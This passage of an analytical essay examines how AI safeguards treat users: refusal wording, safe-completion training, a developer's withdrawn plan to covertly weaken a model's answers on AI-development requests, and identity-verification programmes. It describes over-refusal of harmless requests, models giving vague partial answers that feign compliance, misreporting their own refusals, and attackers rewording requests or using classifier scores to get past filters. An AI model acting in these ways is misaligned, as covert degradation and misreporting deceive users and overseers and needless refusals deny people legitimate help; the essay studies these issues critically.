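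Crisis messages are a harder case. A novelist writing about a character's suicide may see the same helpline number a dozen times, stop noticing it, and then overlook it during a crisis of her own. But a developer still has good reason to show many messages that nobody needs, because an unnecessary one takes only a few seconds to read and leaving out a necessary one could lead to a death. Firefox reduced repetition by remembering which sites a user had decided to trust. A chatbot could likewise remember that the novelist had dismissed the message, but her state of mind can change from one week to the next, and the chatbot might then leave the message out when she needed help.

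## What blocked users are told: blame, reasons and silence

Users who do notice a message may still react badly, especially if it blames them for something they didn't do. Security departments have sent staff messages like this for years, and researchers have measured how well they work.

### Scaring and punishing staff

In *Scaring and Bullying People into Security Won't Work*, Sasse (2015) argues that people pay attention to signs of danger that have proved reliable. They stop trusting a mechanism that often raises false alarms and learn to ignore it. Sasse wanted organisations to use more accurate detection and better tools instead of scaring, tricking or bullying people into compliance.

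One such trick is simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and records who clicks. Employers do this because, as Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm point out, one employee who falls for a real attack can cause major damage, for instance by letting criminals lock the files a business needs. But Murdoch and Sasse, in *Still treating users as the enemy*, argue that the exercises reduce clicks only for a while and never to zero, and that staff lose working time to the extra emails. In a 2020 press release from the German university KIT, Sasse called it unfair to start a campaign without telling staff first.

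Some employers also punish people for security breaches. *Phishing Your Staff*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that 88% of organisations measured click rates and 42% had issued disciplinary warnings for breaches. The 42% covers breaches of every kind, so it doesn't show how many organisations disciplined people for failing a phishing test.

### A phishing trial at a hospital

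When an employee clicks the link in a simulated phishing email, most employers train them with a page that explains the mistake and gives advice on spotting the next phishing email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this training did not make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible.

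*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950. In 2023, it sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either generic or tailored to the email, and either static or interactive. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

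On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Staff also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click.

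Few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Security fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, since the completion rate was 23% for people seeing the training for the first time and 24% for people who had seen it before. Most people had apparently never been interested. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes the same pattern in other recent studies, where results improved even though most participants had not read the material.

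People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were given one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed static training showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive lesson taught people something.

The trial didn't test whether punishment works, because the hospital had assured staff that the results would not affect their jobs. Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain's team in which trained employees did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again. Threats may work about as well as training, but a threatening email also reminds people that phishing exists, and the reminder alone could explain the improvement.

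### How blame hides a design fault

Over the eight months, 56% of the hospital's employees clicked on at least one fake email, while only 3.5% clicked on four or more. Given the published click rates, a little under two-thirds would have clicked at least once if everyone had been equally likely to fall for any given email. The actual share was only a little lower, so although some people were more careful than others, the clicks did not come from a careless few. Security staff at BT had likewise been wrong to blame password resets on "repeat offenders".

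About 5,500 employees clicked on the vacation email. A manager who blames them has 5,500 people to correct and no reason to ask why the email worked. Asking might reveal that the hospital's genuine announcements look much the same, or that a single click shouldn't be enough to let an attacker in. *Security Design* (Schneier, 2016) gives examples of fixes to the system instead of the user. Software can update itself so that users don't have to remember to do it, and a Word document opened inside Google Docs can't infect the user's computer.

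Blame can also make a bad rule impossible to challenge. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) studied the views of chief information security officers, and their paper's title quotes the remark that employees who don't accept the time security takes "are not aware enough". On this view, complaining that a rule takes too long only shows that an employee needs more training.

People who expect punishment also have a reason to hide their mistakes. This matters because employees' reports are useful. Lain and colleagues found that staff who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly and kept reporting over long periods.

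Blaming users is even harder to justify with AI safeguards, because a user whose harmless question triggers a classifier has made no mistake, unlike an employee who clicks on a fake link. A developer that assumes the question was suspicious has no reason to examine the classifier.

### What people think of different refusals

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, the study of refusal styles, researchers asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Before each request, participants read a motive to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or a person looking for jokes to turn against a group. The researchers had used GPT-4o to write five kinds of reply to each request:

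- A direct refusal declined without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal declined and gave the reason.
- A redirection declined and offered related, safer information.
- A partial answer gave general information and left out the details, without mentioning that it had done so.
- A full answer provided everything the user had asked for.

Participants liked full answers best and partial answers second best. Partial answers lowered ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections fell between the two.

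The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall, though participants with a harmful motive reacted somewhat worse to refusals than those with a harmless one. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. This finding is partly circular, because participants rated the reply and its match with their expectations at the same time, and someone annoyed by a reply is likely to say it wasn't what they expected. All the participants were also playing a role, so their reactions may differ from those of a person who needs an answer for work.

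Participants may have rated partial answers highly because they didn't realise they had been refused. The researchers define a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, and they acknowledge that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Yet participants rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, even though a direct refusal makes clear that the model is withholding something. A chemist, for example, might be happy with a vague answer until she tries to use it in the laboratory.

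Developers who train on user ratings could end up with models that hide their refusals by giving partial answers. At the time of the study, most training discouraged this. The researchers tested six reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and these often ranked the partial answer lowest. The nine chatbots they tested seldom gave one.

### The reason a refusal gives

When a model refuses openly, the reason it gives may blame the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies. They drew on linguistic research into how people turn one another down. A person who refuses a favour usually tries to protect the other person's dignity, for example by apologising or blaming a prior commitment.

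The researchers distinguished four kinds of refusal. The examples below are invented and apply them to a chemist's harmless question.

| Reason | What the chemist might read | Who appears responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Nobody in particular |
| Inability | "I don't have that information." | The model |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow answers on this topic." | The developer |
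| Ethics | "This could hurt people, and it would be wrong to help." | The chemist |

Most of the models gave ethical reasons for refusing, and they often described the request as wrong. When they softened a refusal, they usually offered a safer alternative rather than using tactful wording. Li and colleagues worry that such replies may shame or provoke people in sensitive situations, though they did not test how users reacted. In about 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error message.

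All 200 requests were harmful, so a moral objection may often have been fair, as when someone asks for help with stalking and is told that stalking is wrong. The same objection is unfair when a harmless request is blocked by mistake. Most blocked requests probably come from ordinary users, so a refusal that treats the sender as a wrongdoer will usually be wrong. Citing a policy is safer because the developer does restrict the topic, whatever the user intended. Claiming inability is also polite, but it is false if the model could have answered.

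### Refusals to people in distress

The wording matters most when the user is vulnerable. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated real refusals, taken mainly from news reports and Reddit, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

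Professionals' average rating was 4.07 and users' was 3.64, both close to neutral. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small and opinions varied widely. Participants expected refusals to be less harmful in the long term (4.07) than in the hours afterwards (3.49). The researchers acknowledge that people mostly post about bad experiences online, which probably made the examples worse than typical refusals.

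In the interviews, how a refusal affected people depended on what they had expected. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and heard friends describe wonderful conversations. He came to think of ChatGPT as something like a friend, and a refusal from a friend hurts more than an error message from a program. Both users and professionals wanted a chatbot to explain its limits before anyone relied on it.

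Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases: the user's prior expectations, the refusal itself, its wording, the help it points to, and what happens afterwards. They recommend, in the same order, that a chatbot try to clarify what the user means before refusing, stay supportive while it refuses, suggest help suited to the person's situation, and remain available afterwards. A helpline number followed by silence would fail several of these recommendations, even if a safety test counted it as a correct refusal.

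They also count a reply as a refusal if it changes the subject without answering. By that standard, a developer can't eliminate refusals just by training a model to stop using the words "I can't".

### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the request

OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* opens with two versions of a question about igniting pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The technical details requested were the same, but one version was worded like an engineering exercise and the other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second in a single sentence. Its response depended on its judgement of the user's intent, although answers to both would have been equally dangerous.

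Safe-completion training, which focuses on the answer instead of the request, has two stages:

1. The model studies examples in which another model has consulted OpenAI's safety policy and chosen one of three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and an alternative.
2. The model then practises on further requests and receives a reward for each answer. The reward is h × s, where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

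Some invented scores show how the reward works.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, with one detail that is slightly too specific | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A flat refusal now gets a low reward, so the model learns to look for something useful that it can safely provide. But the formula also allows some loss of safety in exchange for a more helpful answer. If the last answer had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.64, and the model would learn to include the extra detail. The formula is therefore less strict than the paper's stated aim of keeping every answer within the policy.

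Intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would offer anyone else.

OpenAI tested safe-completions by comparing two versions of an experimental model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5, which uses the method. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

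| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental models | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 improved on o3 in many other ways. In a separate test graded by an AI model, GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use questions 9 percentage points more often than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

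The AI-graded scores for helpfulness deserve less weight. The grading scale defined a hard refusal as the lowest score, so a model that replaced refusals with almost any relevant advice would score higher. The human reviewers didn't use that scale, but they were judging other people's requests and couldn't know whether an answer would have been enough for the person who asked.

Unlike the partial answers that participants liked in *Let Them Down Easy!*, GPT-5's reply to the pyrogen question listed what it would not provide. It then pointed to fire safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered a circuit template without numbers. A professional would know what was missing and where to get it. This openness may make an answer less popular. Of the five replies in the study, redirection was the most similar, and participants rated it below the vague partial answer, although it may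 also have given them less information.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses. It proposes a method that adjusts a model while it is running, so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. But partial answers remain rare for clearly harmful requests, making up only 4% of the replies that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models.

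### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its fallback notices did not cover every safeguard. A paragraph in the 319-page system card described a safeguard that would work without any notice to the user. It applied to requests for help building leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the paragraph. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or applying a small amount of extra training. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. A user could easily have taken such a failure for an ordinary mistake.

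Anthropic did not want to help other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some companies to ignore the terms.

Objections began within hours, and Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) collected several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reported a more practical objection, that hidden changes could distort researchers' evaluations of the model.

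Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, however frustrating they were. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, opposed the restriction because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. A forum review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the restriction legitimate, even if the motive was partly commercial, but called the original approach a serious mistake.

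The next day, Anthropic apologised and told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, Fable would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to match. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

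### The trade-off between hidden and visible safeguards

Anthropic explained why it first chose a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives.

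The reasoning is sound within limits. Someone who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through, so the developer needs a wide safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. Someone who can't tell that a safeguard has acted doesn't know when to try again, so the developer can draw the boundary closer to what it wants to stop.

This is the military need-to-know doctrine applied to AI, and Adams and Sasse's objection still holds, because keeping users ignorant also does damage. A programmer who sees a fallback notice can switch to another tool, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend a day looking for an error in her own work, or never discover what went wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visible safeguard wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, costing users $10 each time, while a hidden one wrongly weakens only 50 answers, costing them $500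 each time. The hidden safeguard makes one-twentieth as many mistakes, but they cost users $25,000 in total instead of $10,000.

The secrecy also affects people whose answers were never weakened. Suppose that Fable gives a poor answer 5% of the time for ordinary reasons, and that every answer the safeguard affects is poor. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so for an average user it would cause fewer than one in 100 poor answers. In an organisation where it affected 30% of requests, it would cause about nine in ten. Since Anthropic didn't tell users whether the safeguard affected their requests, any AI researcher who got a bad answer had reason to suspect it.

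Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would also have been hard to check. Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the developer would have had to find its errors without their complaints.

Silence may not have hindered the intended targets much either. A company that can build a leading AI model can test the code it receives and compare it with another model's answer, which is harder for an academic with a small budget. The safeguard might therefore have been easiest to detect for the organisations Anthropic most wanted to stop, but nobody had time to test this.

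Anthropic's choices in other fields further weaken the case for secrecy. It made its biology and cybersecurity safeguards visible from the start, although a successful attacker could do immediate harm in those fields. It accepted the risk that attackers would probe these safeguards and set wide margins to compensate. It could have done the same for AI development, though this would have meant more false positives or a later launch.

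A hidden safeguard would be easier to defend if the developer had strong independent evidence against a particular account, for example from a criminal investigation. In that case, a notice could prompt the attacker to move elsewhere, and hiding the safeguard would put few innocent people at risk. Fable's safeguard was triggered by the subject of a request, and many honest researchers ask about the same subjects as the people Anthropic was worried about.

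### Other quiet changes

Users had already accused Anthropic of not being open. Goldman mentions a wave of complaints earlier in 2026, after the company changed Claude Code without announcing it and developers said the tool had become worse. That episode may help explain why people reacted so strongly in June, although the change was not a safeguard aimed at particular requests.

Products built on someone else's model can also switch models without telling users. A company that connects its software to Fable can choose automatic fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic reports the switch in the data it returns to the company, but the company decides whether to tell its customers. A patient using a health app, for example, might not know that a weaker model answered one of her questions.

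A model can withhold help without notifying the user, even when the developer has no such policy. Li and colleagues point out that some models silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that instead. They also found that a model's descriptions of its own behaviour are unreliable, since its output may state a refusal and then give the answer, or state that help will follow and then not provide it. A developer that wants users to know about every block therefore can't rely on the model's output, and a notice generated by the surrounding software is more dependable.

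### What a refusal can safely say

Some information about a safeguard helps ordinary users a great deal and attackers very little, but the need-to-know doctrine treats all information about the safeguard as equally useful to an attacker.

| Information | Use to an ordinary user | Use to an attacker | Disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block or fallback has happened | Knows not to rely on the answer and can look elsewhere | Learns that the attempt failed | Yes |
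| The category, such as cybersecurity | Understands the reason and can report a mistake | Usually knows the topic already | Yes |
| How to appeal | Can get the mistake corrected | Can appeal too, but draws attention to the account | Yes |
| The exact words that triggered the block | Can reword the question | Can reword the attack | Usually not |
| The classifier's numerical score | Of little use | Can see which changes bring an attack closer to success | No |

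The score is the most dangerous item because it makes probing much more efficient. Suppose an attacker tries 12 versions of a request and the classifier blocks them all. Seeing only that each one failed gives the attacker little guidance. But if the attacker can also see that the score fell from 0.97 to 0.81 on the seventh attempt, they know which change to build on.

A notice about the block itself gives attackers information, as Anthropic said, because it lets them count their failures and successes. Any open refusal gives them the same information. Only a hidden safeguard avoids this, but honest users then suffer from not knowing it was applied.

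Fable's current notices already meet part of this standard, and software connected directly to the model also receives the refusal's category. A notice to the chemist might say that an automated check on chemistry questions stopped her request, that such checks often stop legitimate work, and that she can ask for a review. This gives a policy reason without accusing her.

Naming a category needs more care when the subject is personal. A label such as "self-harm" might help a programmer see why an app stopped working, but a person in distress could read it as a diagnosis or an accusation. Tang and colleagues' participants would want the reply to begin with support.

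An appeal is only useful if somebody answers in time. Anthropic lets users appeal against a ban, but a security team in the middle of an attack can't wait days for a decision about one blocked request. Quick reviews could also help the developer. Fewer honest users would reword blocked questions if they had a better option, so repeated attempts would be stronger evidence of an attack on the safeguards.

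## Asking users to prove they are harmless

An appeal can correct one wrong block, but a penetration tester who needs exploits daily would have to appeal daily. Trusted access programmes let such a person prove their credentials once instead. In 2025 Anthropic was doing this by hand, exempting some users from its classifiers after examining whether their organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and protected its information. Anthropic and OpenAI now run formal programmes with application forms, identity checks and legal terms.

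### How Anthropic verifies security professionals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access to the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic named one tier after red teams, which are groups that attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
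| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant proves their identity. Individuals show a physical photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
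2. The applicant describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms. Organisations must also state that they have certain protections in place, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.
3. Red Team applicants supply further evidence. A testing firm might show that a public catalogue of software flaws recently credited it with a discovery. A company's own red team has to name its leader, document the company's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
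4. Anthropic makes a decision. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier get that tier while the review of the higher one continues. Those it turns down can reapply after seven days.
5. On most business products, an administrator then has to switch on the access for particular people.

The confirmation in step 3 covers whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack, which a classifier can't tell from a request. It is only the applicant's word, given once for all future tests, but Anthropic has identified the organisation giving it.

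Some requests stay blocked in every tier, including help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything the user says is malicious. In a September 2026 email about the programme, Anthropic wrote that it would also keep blocking ransomware development, whatever a user's status.

In return, members normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. People may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

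### Biology and OpenAI's programmes

Approval for cybersecurity doesn't change Anthropic's biology safeguards. A virologist has to apply to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, through which Anthropic offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology restrictions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had developed a biology access programme with the US government.

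The programme met a need that cheaper subscriptions could not. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, published in August 2026, offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, but Fable was still sending professional virology questions to a weaker model at the time.

OpenAI restricts its biology access to institutions it selects. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for organisations that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI examines their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". Under the terms of its Trusted Access Biology Program, a customer commits a material breach of contract if it fails to report a change to the information on its application.

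OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now under the *Daybreak* name, is open to individuals and organisations. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one go back to standard access.

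OpenAI may require organisations to describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. It then decides how much access to give, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion measures usefulness rather than harmlessness, so an honest administrator who protects one small charity might do poorly on it.

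The legal terms add a financial risk. If someone violates the terms while using a customer's approved access and a third party suffers a loss, the customer has to cover OpenAI's liability. The usual limits on what a customer might owe don't apply. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this. A large bank can probably absorb this risk more easily than a consultancy with three employees.

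### What verification adds

Verification replaces a guess about the sender with evidence, such as a passport, a registered company or a record of published security work, that is harder to fake than a typed claim. This evidence can completely change the threshold calculation.

Suppose 100,000 people want help writing exploits and 1,000 of them are hostile. The developer's threshold for blocking is a one in 1,000 chance of hostility, so it blocks everyone. It then introduces verification. Everyone applies, and the check accepts 80% of the harmless applicants and 2% of the hostile ones.

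| Group | Harmless people | Hostile people | Chance that a member is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People who pass | 79,200 | 20 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| People who fail | 19,800 | 980 | about 1 in 21 |

The developer can now help 79,200 professionals while blocking 98% of the hostile people. No classifier could have achieved this if both groups typed the same requests. Verification also makes a strict default easier to justify, because it no longer shuts out every professional.

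The 20 hostile people who pass get more help than before, so each may cause more harm. Attackers also have a new reason to steal verified accounts, which helps explain the passkeys and other login rules. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks won't prevent all misuse and says they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

Monitoring strengthens the evidence that a user is harmless. The essay *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with banking, where banks learn a customer's normal activity so that they can spot anything unusual. A passport shows who someone is but not what they will do with an exploit. A developer that keeps a member's requests can at least check them against the work described in the application. The essay leaves open whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection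 against lawsuits.

The table's last row also shows that the 19,800 harmless people who failed now belong to a group nearly five times as suspicious as the original one. If the developer tightened its default safeguards in response, it would penalise honest users for lacking paperwork.

### What applicants complain about

Some applicants have had little trouble. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning, and the company approved the researcher within three hours. The newsletter called the block "the right call". Reclaim Security, another approved applicant, said the programme let its researchers think like attackers "without fighting default safeguards", though this comes from Reclaim's own publicity.

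Others may wait much longer. Anthropic originally aimed to decide within two business days. In October 2026, an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page listed a target of seven business days. The current targets depend on the tier, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. These are only targets, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people apply, how many they approve or how long applicants actually wait, so there is no way to tell whether three hours is typical.

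Even a two-day wait for approval is too long during an attack, so a company that wants to use a commercial model in an emergency has to get approved in advance. Small organisations are probably less likely to plan that far ahead.

Identity checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported passing the check run by Persona, an identity verification company, but still being told that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. The user said Anthropic had verified them instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter who earns rewards by finding flaws in systems whose owners have invited the search, reported that the check kept failing and restarting.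 Another user replied that the process had worked on an iPhone or iPad but caused trouble on Windows and Android.

Two forum posts show how serious one of these failures can be, though they don't establish how common the failures are. OpenAI warns that people who attempt several verifications may lose access. Someone stuck in a faulty loop is likely to try again, and OpenAI's system might then treat the repeated attempts as suspicious. If the error message gives both a failed identity check and an ineligible account as possible reasons, the user can't tell whether to take a better photograph or give up.

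./techtipsy, the developer who turned to GLM 5.3, had broader objections. He asked why he needed permission to protect his own service when criminals use unrestricted models, and pointed out that nobody has to show ID to buy a kitchen knife. His point about criminals weakens the case for verification only where unrestricted models are good enough for the attack. If the commercial model is much more capable, keeping criminals away from it still has value.

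Anthropic says people don't need verification for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or fixing known problems, which answers part of his complaint. If he only wanted the one-line fix, he had run into a false positive, and asking for his passport was the wrong remedy. But he also wanted to know whether published attack code could work against his service, and Anthropic lists that kind of testing among the reasons to apply for verification.

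He also worried about confidential data, because he believed members gave up any exemption from data retention. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for an earlier version of the programme, did exclude organisations whose data Anthropic did not retain. The company now lets organisations keep an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos. It is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. These measures address the privacy problem for eligible enterprises but not for individuals on monthly subscriptions, who must accept retention or go without access.

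Approval doesn't end the inconsistent refusals that security professionals described to TechCrunch. Anthropic warns members to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows. In its September email, it asked users to check that they were using the approved account and then report the block through a special form. OpenAI has a help article on refusals for people using Daybreak with Codex. An approved tester may therefore provide documents, accept monitoring and still have to reword requests.

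### Roles change faster than records

Companies have long struggled to keep permissions up to date. Many use role-based access control, which gives everyone in a job the same set of permissions. The records are right when an administrator enters them, but they become outdated as people change jobs, cover for sick colleagues and join temporary projects. The newcomer in Kirlappos and colleagues' study borrowed logins while he waited for the records to be updated.

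AI developers' programmes have the same weakness. With Red Team Access, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, so a programmer who joins that team for one urgent investigation may not qualify. In the console for software developers, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users, and if adding one person takes an organisation over it, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls.

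Permissions can also give access to people who don't need it. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including people who don't work in security. An employee who moves from the red team to sales keeps access until an administrator removes it. Anthropic tells organisations to treat its permissions like any other privileged access, but that relies on record-keeping that many companies already do badly.

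People with several roles are even harder to accommodate. The forum user whom Anthropic had approved worked for a large company but wanted OpenAI's tools for personal research. A tester might attack clients' systems for a consultancy, teach at a university and hunt for bugs at weekends. She would need her consultancy's access for the first job and a separate application by the university for the second. For the third, she could apply as an individual, but only for Defense Access. She could ask the same question in each role and get three different answers. OpenAI allows an individual to verify only one account or organisation, so she might have to choose a single role there.

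Testing firms need another approval for client work, because Anthropic's standard permission covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm first has to qualify for a tier and then apply separately for each service it sells. If Anthropic met its targets of two weeks for the first step and about one week for the second, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could use the model for its main business.

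Employees would probably work around slow approvals, as they have with other slow permissions. Someone without access could ask an approved colleague to run a request, and the developer's monitoring would then attribute it to the wrong person. This workaround doesn't appear in any of the complaints about these programmes, but companies would have reason to keep it quiet.

### Who can't pass

Anyone whose work leaves little public evidence is at a disadvantage. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. AppSec Santa inferred from early approvals that published research, named discoveries and conference talks helped applicants. A specialist who spends years responding to confidential breaches may have none of these.

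Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not the tier that covers exploit development, however good their record. Small firms can apply for that tier, but those with neither an accreditation nor a recent credited discovery need at least two testers with recognised certificates, a business registration at least a year old and a recent document from a client. These requirements exclude new firms and people working alone.

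Students have even less to show. A first-year student in a defence competition may have permission for the work but no published discoveries. A university can apply on its students' behalf, but a student applying alone needs a paid plan, acceptable ID and some security work to describe, even though they may want to use the model to learn how to do that work.

An applicant's nationality can matter more than their conduct. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries and territories on its list. In its October guidance, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give up its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation for Specialized Access, so a company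 that tests a power grid outside the US depends partly on the US government for the strongest help.

These rules respond to real risks. A government could force an honest company to hand over its account, and no evidence of the company's good character would rule that out. But the company can't remove this risk the way it could earn a missing certificate.

Developers could reach some of the people left out by letting trusted organisations vouch for them. A bug bounty platform already knows its researchers and which systems they may attack. A competition organiser could vouch for its students for one weekend. This access would end when the permission ended, so it would match the permission better than a general approval does. The developer would have to verify the platforms and organisers, but there are far fewer of them than researchers and students.

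### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT estimates users' ages before asking for proof. OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 to decide which accounts probably belong to people under 18. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. Users it classifies as minors get stronger restrictions on content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age. An adult can have them removed by sending a selfie to Persona.

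OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched the system. But teenagers are far more common among users than attackers are, so a larger share of the flags should be correct. If 100,000 of a million users were minors, and the system identified 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. Two-thirds of its restrictions would be correct, compared with about 1% of the blocks in the earlier invented example of misuse. The 45,000 adults would still have to choose between using a chatbot designed for teenagers and having their face scanned.

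Proof also works better for age checks than in cybersecurity, because a valid ID can show that someone is an adult but not what a security researcher intends to do. A selfie is weaker evidence than an ID because software has to estimate age from a face, and a 19-year-old may look 17. Young adults are therefore more likely to need a second form of proof. They may also be more likely to be mistaken for minors in the first place, if they use ChatGPT much as teenagers do.

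Unlike a block on exploits, the restriction mainly protects the user, which affects the harm a mistake does. A teenager misjudged as an adult loses a protection meant for them. An adult misjudged as a teenager may lose little if she uses ChatGPT for recipes, but a novelist writing a violent scene loses some of the help she relies on. A quick appeal won't help her if she doesn't want to give a company an image of her face.

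## How to measure what suspicion costs

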